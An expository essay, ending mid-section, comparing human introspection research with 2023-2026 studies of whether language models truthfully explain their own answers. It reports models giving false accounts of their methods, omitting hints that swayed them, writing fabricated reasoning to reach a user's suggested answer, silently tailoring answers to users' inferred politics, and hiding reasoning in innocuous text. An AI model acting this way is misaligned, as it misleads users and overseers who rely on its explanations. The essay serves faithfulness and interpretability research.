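Suppose a woman choosing between homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her. One that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.555, so she takes the larger home. Once she has made enough choices, a researcher can estimate the weights that best fit them.

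When choosing, people often take shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute or giving equal weight to all those they care about. Only about 40% of the participants used the full calculation, in which each attribute has its own weight. Older studies had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have marked people wrong for correctly describing a simpler method.

The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of movies. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still .75 and .82 when those people were excluded. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their whole method correctly, when one in six would have done so by chance. When asked to predict the average correlation for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed .44 on average, and only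 three guessed as high as .80.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each observer all the choices of one participant and paid the observer for accuracy. These observers had far more information than those in 1977, but their correlations were lower than the participants' by .17 for homes and .25 for movies. The participants might have had an advantage other than introspection, such as remembering that they had always hated small homes. But people with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against that explanation. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a related experiment on language models.

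Participants' accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective did no better. The task also made accurate reports easier, because the table listed the attributes and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. The shoppers had no such list, and one would probably not have included position. People may therefore know which of the reasons they considered mattered most and still miss an influence they never considered.

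Results are less encouraging for school choice. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports average correlations of only .39 and .40 between how important parents said each attribute was and how much it weighed in their choices. In one of its studies, 16% of choices would have been different if parents had followed their stated weights. These correlations compare different people on one attribute, whereas Morris and colleagues compared different attributes within one person, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

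Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would be especially unaware of influences such as position or a number they had just seen. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases of this general kind, including anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a person's estimate toward it. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated with the real effects at .3 to .45. These correlations are much weaker than the results for homes, but they are hard to reconcile with complete unawareness. Some participants may have worked out the effect only when the researchers asked about it.

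People even seem to notice some biases in what they see. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, briefly showed people between 11 and 100 dots. People guessed too low and, when asked, correctly said so. They could have answered from experience, knowing that people undercount crowds, but that explanation fits less well with two other experiments, in which people's answers tracked their errors from trial to trial. One used an illusion in which the circles around a target change how large it looks. But people can know that an estimate is too high without knowing how their visual system produced it.

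### Using the same faculty on oneself and others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people understand their own thoughts with the faculty they use to understand other people's. His theory could explain both the accurate reports and the confabulated ones. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he says that the only difference is in the evidence. People can interpret their own behavior as they would a friend's frown or tone of voice, but they can also interpret their inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can observe. In his theory, people have no direct access to their judgments and decisions, so they have to infer them.

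People may not notice that they are interpreting themselves. They often seem to just see that a friend is annoyed, although they must have worked it out from her face. If they interpret themselves as quickly, a false account of their own reasons would feel just like a true one, as seems to have happened in the choice-blindness experiments.

Carruthers can also explain why participants report the weights more accurately than observers do. Someone choosing a home may have thought in words, "Not with that kitchen." She could later use that thought as evidence, but an observer could not. Her advantage therefore shows that she had private evidence, not that she observed her decision directly.

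Research on children gives the theory some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Gopnik argues that children begin to recognize that they held a false belief a moment ago at about the same age as they begin to recognize false beliefs in others. That suggests the same ability underlies both, though a child who can't say what she believed a moment ago might still have direct access to what she believes now.

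The main objection to Carruthers's argument is that confabulation shows only that people *sometimes* interpret themselves. They might usually detect their thoughts directly and interpret only when they can't. Carruthers could answer that people would then notice the difference, and they evidently don't. But people often can't tell whether they remember something or imagined it, so they might also be unable to tell whether they detected a thought or inferred it.

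Thoughts without words or images, which the Würzburg observers said they had, would be a harder case for Carruthers. If people can know about such thoughts while sitting still and saying nothing, it is unclear what evidence they could be interpreting. Carruthers would have to say that the observers overlooked a faint image or inferred the thought from their situation.

### What people assume about their own experience

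The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to reduce such disagreements by asking about single moments. A participant carries a beeper that sounds at unpredictable times, notes what she was experiencing just before each beep, and discusses her notes in an interview hours later. In *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions*, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2013) debate whether this method can keep people's assumptions out of their reports.

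The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people rebuild memories, partly from what they know about the world, rather than retrieving them intact. One study participant was imagining warplanes when a beeper sounded, and later described jets with tapered noses and dark gray steel. She may have seen those details in her mind, or added them because she knew what warplanes look like. Schwitzgebel does not think anyone could remove this background knowledge and still remember in the ordinary way.

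Hurlburt agrees that nobody can do without presuppositions and that memories several hours old are partly reconstructed, but he thinks memories from the first second or so are less affected. He is more worried about assumptions that people are attached to and therefore never check. For example, one scientist wrote that people talk to themselves at every waking moment, but when Hurlburt and a colleague sampled people's experience, they found inner speech only about a quarter of the time, and hardly ever in some people.

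Hurlburt's best example is Michael Kane, who published a description of the inner experience of Tourette syndrome in 1994, based on his own introspection. Kane reported frequent inner speech and mental images. When he later carried a beeper, he was surprised to find that both were rare. His belief about his own mind had been an implicit premise of his self-report, and years of introspection had not corrected it. The beeper reports are probably more accurate, since Kane took notes immediately and the results contradicted his expectations. But they also depended on interviews, and the interviewer's expectations could have influenced them.

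Both men distrust Petitmengin's way of helping people relive an experience, because reliving it may add something new. In her experiment, the photograph shows whether participants remember the right face, but there is no comparable check on whether the reasons they recall are the ones that led to their choice.

Schwitzgebel gave people beepers and asked whether they could feel their left foot at each beep. Hurlburt similarly objects that this question directs people to Schwitzgebel's categories instead of their own experience. Morris and colleagues also chose which influences people should consider, by giving them nine scales. A participant who tended to pick whichever home appeared on the right could not have reported that tendency on any of the scales.

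## Language models' explanations of their own answers, 2023 to 2026

A person who tends to pick whichever home appears on the right may never notice this habit. Researchers can detect such influences more easily in a language model, because they can ask it the same question with and without the influence and examine the activations behind each answer. When researchers compared these results with the model's explanations, they often found that the model had described a method it had not used or left out what had changed its answer.

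### Where an explanation comes from

If someone asks a language model for the capital of France and then asks how it knew, the model computes its explanation only after it has answered "Paris". Older rule-based programs could print the rule they had just applied, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, but a language model has no such rule to print.

The model can still draw on more than the words of the conversation. As it processes each token, it stores some of the numbers it computes in every layer and uses them to process later tokens. This store is called the key-value cache. The numbers stored for the word "Paris" can differ between conversations, depending on what came before it.

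In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models use this store to report where an answer came from. After reading "The capital of France is Paris," a model answered "Paris" and reported that the answer came from the document. After reading a sentence about snow, it gave the same answer but reported relying on its own knowledge.

The researchers then edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Removing or replacing the document changed none of the reports. But when they replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from the other conversation, every report changed to match that conversation. A model that had read only about snow now reported that "Paris" came from the document.

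A self-report is *grounded* if the state it describes caused it, so that a different state would have produced a different report. These reports depended on a state inside the model, but they may not have been grounded. The stored numbers might reflect only the presence of a relevant document, not whether the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues also did not test how accurate such reports are in ordinary use. Their experiment shows that an explanation can draw on the earlier computation, but not that it always does.

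### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They found two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" and arrives at "near 92".
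- The other works out the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "ends in 5".

The two paths together give the right answer, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path involves carrying a 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

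The researchers traced these paths in a simplified copy of the model, then tested some of the features in the model itself. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then misses most of what the model does. They can't rule out that the model also does some carrying that they didn't detect, but the paths they found are enough to produce the answer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another method not taught in school: the model Llama 3.1 8B adds using circular representations of numbers.

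Training makes this kind of mismatch likely. A model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. It can learn to continue "36 + 59 =" using any method that gives 95, because the text does not show which method to use. To continue "How did you get that?", it learns to produce what people usually write, which is that they carried the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) tentatively offers this explanation. This kind of training does not reward the model for making its explanation match its method.

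Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves in a similar way. Anyone who had been to school could have given Claude's explanation without knowing anything about Claude, so it is not evidence of privileged access. Claude's description of what it had done also appears to be false, though carrying the 1 is a good way to check the answer, and people who ask "How did you get that?" often want a way to check. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) asks whether further training could make such descriptions accurate.

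### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike a later explanation, this text can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that what a model writes before it answers can change the answer. They asked three models for lists on which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The share of lists that included the expected item fell from over 99% to 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 7% for the larger of two Qwen models and 14% for the smaller.

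The researchers then asked why the item was missing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the planted reason in 35% of its replies, the larger Qwen model in 71% and the smaller one in 14%. Most of the other replies gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. When the planted reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, the rates dropped to 5%, 18% and 1%. They may be somewhat too low, since the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item was on the list. Training to avoid hateful replies is a more likely explanation for the drop than a lack of access, because both kinds of reason appeared in the same part of the text.

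A model may also invent reasoning before it answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 64, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the steps it wrote down, and it kept getting 8 whatever the user suggested. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but it had actually divided 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

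### The hint experiments

Researchers can look for hidden influences without examining activations. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features regularly swayed the models but the written reasoning did not mention them, much as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

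In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option, using six kinds of hint. When the hint changed the model's answer to that option, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

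Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model judged whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint, and found that it had in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on the hint:

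| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| An automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

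These rates are much higher than those of 2025, but newer models can't fully explain the increase, because DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had also tested, scored 74.8% this time. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader standard, and the online version of the model may have changed. A second way of judging the same reasoning raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within the study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that some newer models acknowledge hints more often.

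Some commercial models did worse on medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini usually followed wrong hints. Claude acknowledged the hints in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a subtler influence on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. For example, a model might have to write about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees after receiving information about the user's politics. This information was sometimes a plain summary and sometimes raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's views. The researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user,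 which is a stricter standard than mentioning the information.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the user's views. They also stated it less often when the information came from a tool, such as one that retrieves the user's emails, than when it was in the user's message. The second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Each of the 11 models that took a separate test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time, so misunderstanding alone does not explain these results. Gema and colleagues may have counted some answers that the information did not influence, because each question had only two sides and a model could have matched the user's by chance. But chance does not explain why every model stated the decision less often in the same conditions.

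### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Hint experiments may make written reasoning look less informative than it usually is, because the model can pick the hinted option without reasoning and write something plausible before its answer. For a long calculation, however, it may have to write down intermediate results. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only through the output token. If a problem takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some intermediate results in the text, where a reader can see something the answer depends on.

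Even then, a model can write down a result without the rule that produced it, as a person thinking aloud can. Young also cites research showing that models can hide reasoning in text that seems to be about something else.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. A hint such as a professor's opinion might lead a model to take an option seriously and find arguments for it, and these arguments might then produce the answer. In cases where small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many of their tests this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one test 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint. In a further analysis, they found that unmentioned hints had part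 of their effect through the written reasoning.

They also had models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentions a hint with probability *p* on each attempt will mention it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

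> 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model mentions the hint one time in seven and its attempts are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will mention it, but someone who asks only once will usually not hear about it. Repeated attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or a visual mark.

An accurate explanation can mislead if it is incomplete. A referee may correctly describe the foul he gave a penalty for without mentioning that he looked for a foul because the crowd was shouting. If someone asks whether the crowd influenced him, his description of the foul doesn't answer the question.

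### What an omitted hint shows about access

A model may mention a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. Young searched each for words such as "professor", which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone reading only that model's final answers might wrongly conclude that it had no information about the hint.

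Young concludes that models suppress what they have acknowledged in their reasoning. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked them to choose an answer, not to list what had influenced them. A keyword search also can't distinguish a model that writes "the professor says B, so I'll choose B" from one that mentions the professor and then argues independently for B. The models that left out the planted reason about Einstein are a clearer case, because the researchers asked them directly.

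A model can mention a hint without having detected the hint's influence. The professor's opinion is in the prompt, so an outsider who read the prompt and saw the model choose the same option could guess that the opinion influenced the answer. The model could make the same guess. To rule this out, researchers have to change something inside the model without changing the text, as Afendulev and colleagues did when they swapped the stored numbers.

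## Whether a language model knows more about itself than an observer does, 2024 to 2026

If a model works out what influenced its answer by rereading the conversation, anyone with the same text can do the same. Since 2024, researchers have looked for evidence of privileged access, meaning cases where the model does better than an outsider. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that models can have such access on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but not reliably or in general. Researchers disagree partly about which outsider to compare the model with.

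### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that it was imitating human writers, and they did not count its account as introspection.

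Their successful example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the temperature *T* determines how much the scores matter:

> probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*)

If one token scores two points higher than another, the model picks it about 55 times as often at a temperature of 0.5, but less than four times as often at 1.5. Temperature takes effect only after the model has computed its scores, so the model has no direct access to it. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding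 "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature had affected the answer through the sentence, so the report met their definition of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he says he has a fever, the fever helped to cause his report, but he learned about it as anyone else could have. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use that takes no more computation. Comșa and Shanahan had suggested that a model could reason about its sampling temperature in a hidden inner monologue. That would make no difference under the stricter definition, because an outsider could still ask the model for a sentence and judge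 the temperature from it.

Song and colleagues also tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged the temperature of their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and no better than chance. The reports therefore did not meet the stricter definition, and they were too inaccurate to do well on the looser one.

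Temperature may be an unfair test because the model does not compute it. Other experiments have tested how well models can predict their own answers, which they do compute.

### Predicting one's own answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", it should reply "u". In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) took trained models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on thousands of such questions. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own answers, and a second model on the same facts about the first. Then they tested both on types of prompt that were not in the fine-tuning data.

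Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own answers 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers leveled off at about 35%.

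Binder and colleagues also changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any questions about itself. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%, so it had not simply memorized a description of itself during the earlier training.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by *self-simulation*, internally computing the answer it would give and then picking out the second letter. This resembles Evans's account of how people know their beliefs, since the model would answer a question about itself by considering the question it would face. Self-simulation would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, because they can't compute a long text before writing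 its first word.

Self-simulation would let a model predict what it will say, but not explain why. Binder and colleagues came closer to testing whether models know what influences their answers when they trained models to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama's predictions about itself were correct 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were correct 76.5% of the time.

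The main result also depends on who counts as an outsider. Llama predicted its own answers better than another model did, but anyone with access to Llama can give it the prompt and check the second letter of its answer. This takes no more computation than asking Llama for a prediction, so self-simulation would not count as introspection on a strict reading of Song and colleagues' definition. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access.

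### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model might also predict itself well because no other model is so similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models without training them to describe themselves. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The researchers compared two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model prefers, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". One was to measure how probable the model made each sentence:

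> preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The other method was to ask the model which sentence was better English. If models have privileged access to their knowledge of grammar, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

The answers correlated only weakly with the probabilities, never above .25, even when both came from the same model. Similar models matched each other better than dissimilar ones, but after the researchers controlled for similarity, no model had an advantage in describing itself. They found the same when they asked models which of two words should come next, even in nonsense sentences with no right answer, where agreement between models could not be explained by their all being correct.

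A model may be reporting on its own state even if a nearly identical model's report fits that state equally well, because two such models can each report on their own state and give the same answer. But the models did no better than less similar models either, once the researchers had adjusted for similarity. The weak correlations suggest that the models were answering from different knowledge than they used to assign probabilities.

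The two experiments may be compatible, since the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models' privileged access as still debated and leaves open whether they have any before fine-tuning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models predict themselves better than others can because they have access to the concepts they have learned. It adds that this does not show they are aware of their own processing.

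### Tendencies that nobody had described to the model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways without ever describing the behavior to them. They trained one model on choices that favored a gamble over a smaller but certain reward, and when asked, it described itself as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes what another model could say after training on programs with security flaws: "The code I write is insecure."

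This is the closest these experiments come to a thinker reporting an implicit premise. The model chose as if a large gain was worth the risk, and it could describe this tendency, although nobody had described it to the model. But it may not have found the tendency by examining itself, since the training could have changed its self-description along with its choices. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the text the model first learned from might already have linked unsafe code with people's admissions that they write it.

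Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on smaller models and found a simple mechanism. Adding the same list of numbers to a model's activations for every prompt made all of the answers about risk and 87% of those about code describe the trained tendency, about the same as after fine-tuning.

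One change can therefore produce a self-description as accurate as the one fine-tuning produces. Similarly, a foul mood may make a man snap at a waiter and also tell a friend that he is an irritable person. He would have described himself differently in a better mood, but he need not have noticed how he treated the waiter. The lists of numbers for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and neither produced much self-description about the other tendency. This makes it less likely that the models detected both tendencies through one general ability to inspect themselves.

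### Gregor Samsa's washing machine

A model can easily get "risky" right by guessing, since there are only two possible answers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two things of the same kind, such as two condos or two refrigerators. Each character gave the options' five features random weights between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices per character that followed these weights, but the training examples never stated the weights.

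The researchers then asked each model, in a new conversation, how heavily it was weighting each feature. The correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the model's choices was .54 for the larger model and .50 for the smaller one. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because a character was as likely to want a small condo as a large one, and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to these weights. Morris and colleagues had found that people who chose between homes reported their own weights more accurately.

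Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, which they could examine internally. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses washing machines. A machine's score is a weighted sum of its features, as a home's value was in Morris and colleagues' experiment, but here the weights can be negative, and each feature counts from 0 at the bottom of its range to 1 at the top.

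Suppose Gregor gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −30, and the machines are otherwise the same. Noise ranges from 40 to 80 decibels and price from $300 to $1,300. A 50-decibel machine that costs $1,100 scores −25 for noise and −24 for price, or −49 in total. A 70-decibel machine that costs $500 scores −75 and −6, or −81. Gregor therefore chooses the quieter machine, and during training the model learns only which letter, A or B, stands for it.

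The researchers compared the weights they had assigned, the weights that best explained the model's choices, and the weights it reported. They did this for saved copies of a model called Qwen3-32B from different points in its training. The table gives the average correlations across all 100 characters:

| Saved copy | Assigned weights and choices | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
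| Checkpoint 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model mostly chose as Gregor would, but it could not say what he cared about. The weights were implicit premises of its choices. By the second checkpoint, it could report them fairly accurately, although nobody had trained it to report anything. A system may therefore become able to state a premise simply because it keeps using that premise.

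This did not happen in every model. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose just as well, but two of them ended up giving reports that tended to contradict their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain. In Google's Gemma-4, reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before it answered, in a single run, its reports matched its choices fairly well throughout training, perhaps because it could try out a choice in its reasoning before describing its preferences.

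Even when a report of this kind is accurate, an outsider could learn most of its content without it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that anyone who can observe enough of the model's choices can estimate its weights. Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 single-token choices per character to do this, whereas they averaged 24 reports, which were much longer. The reports would probably not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, however accurate they became.

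### Checking a report from the inside

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the accurate reports were also grounded, meaning that they came from the same preferences that produced the choices. They first removed parts of what the model had learned, layer by layer. Gregor's preferences were five or six layers earlier in the copy that reported accurately than in the copy that did not.

This may matter because a preference that first appears in a late layer can still affect the choice, but earlier layers that help put preferences into words cannot use it. To test this, the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model. Its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40. Training only late layers did not have this effect.

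They then devised a test that does not require reading the reports. They made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. One model in each pair started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. Both chose well, but only the second reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of its new training contributed to its choices, and how much it contributed to its reports. This gave two lists of numbers, **a** and **b**, which they compared using

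> similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A similarity of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 means the two lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate models. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were in layer 38. In the inaccurate models, the reports also depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49.

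These similarity scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by experiment. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behavior on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same amount of behavior. This result is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, and the test would work even if a model wrote its reports in a language nobody could read.

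But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can distinguish the groups without reliably classifying a single model. Some accurate models scored low. They may have used different parts for the two tasks, or they may have been what Atkinson and colleagues call correct confabulators, whose reports are right but do not come from the preferences they describe. All the accurate models began from the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the early one, so the scores might partly reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. A comparison of 100 characters within one model avoids this problem, but its correlation between similarity and accuracy was only .197, barely distinguishable from zero.

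The experiment also concerns standing preferences. The model makes no choices in the conversation where it reports, so it may be recalling what it has learned about Gregor, much as a novelist knows what her characters like. A report grounded in the same stored preference as the choices still does not describe how the model reached any particular choice.

### Training models to explain themselves

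Researchers can also train models on correct descriptions of themselves. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct weights for half of the characters, then asked about the other half. The correlations rose from .54 and .50 to .74 and .75. Reports also improved for characters who had not appeared in the earlier training, whose preferences the models had to imagine. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim their models were introspecting, since the first round of training might have taught the models to describe the weights as well as use them.

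In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues ran experiments on a model and trained it on the results to teach it how it works. In one task, the model received a multiple-choice question with a hint and had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Qwen3-8B got this entirely right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. A Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen reached only 58.1%. This result favors privileged access more than the one in *Looking Inward*, where models had no advantage in predicting whether they would be swayed.

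In another task, models had to describe what a pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's activations responded to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100. Qwen scored 70, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, scored 77. A much larger Llama model scored only 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. Success seems to depend partly on how similar the two models' activations are, so a closely related model may describe them as well as the model itself does.

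This may also explain a result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). A model's explanation of its answer helped others predict that model's behavior more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. But the other models were all from different families, so the comparison doesn't show whether an explanation from a model in the same family would have helped as much.

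Questions about hints are also unusually simple, because the researchers already know what might have influenced the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. For example, the names of a short program's two inputs misled Google's Gemma-3-27B about which random numbers the program could produce. The model made a mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

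Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether changing the prompt would change their behavior. The models improved, even on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models used introspection or privileged access to do this.

Outside observers had trouble with these questions too. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI model a transcript and asked it to predict how changing the prompt would affect the first model's behavior. It did no better when it could also use tools that describe the first model's activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the detail being changed and the behavior, but they hardly ever stated that one caused the other.

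## Altering a model's internal state and asking what it notices, 2025 to 2026

When researchers ask a model about an ordinary answer it gave, they seldom know exactly which internal state produced that answer, so they have little to check the model's report against. They can avoid this problem by creating the state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added patterns representing known concepts to the activations of several Claude models, then asked the models whether they noticed anything. The best models sometimes did, and other researchers have since argued about what those models were noticing.

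### How concept injection works

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. This left a list of numbers, or vector, that distinguishes bread from other topics. In a later conversation, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength α and added it to the model's activations at that layer:

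> **h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Here **h** is the list of activations the model computed for a token, **v** is the concept vector, and **h**′ is what the next layer receives. If three of the numbers in **h** were 3, −1 and 2, and the matching numbers in **v** were 0, 2 and 1, an injection of strength 2 would change those in **h** to 3, 3 and 4. A large model has thousands of these numbers for each token. Injection strengths are hard to compare across studies because some researchers first scale every vector to the same length, as in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025).

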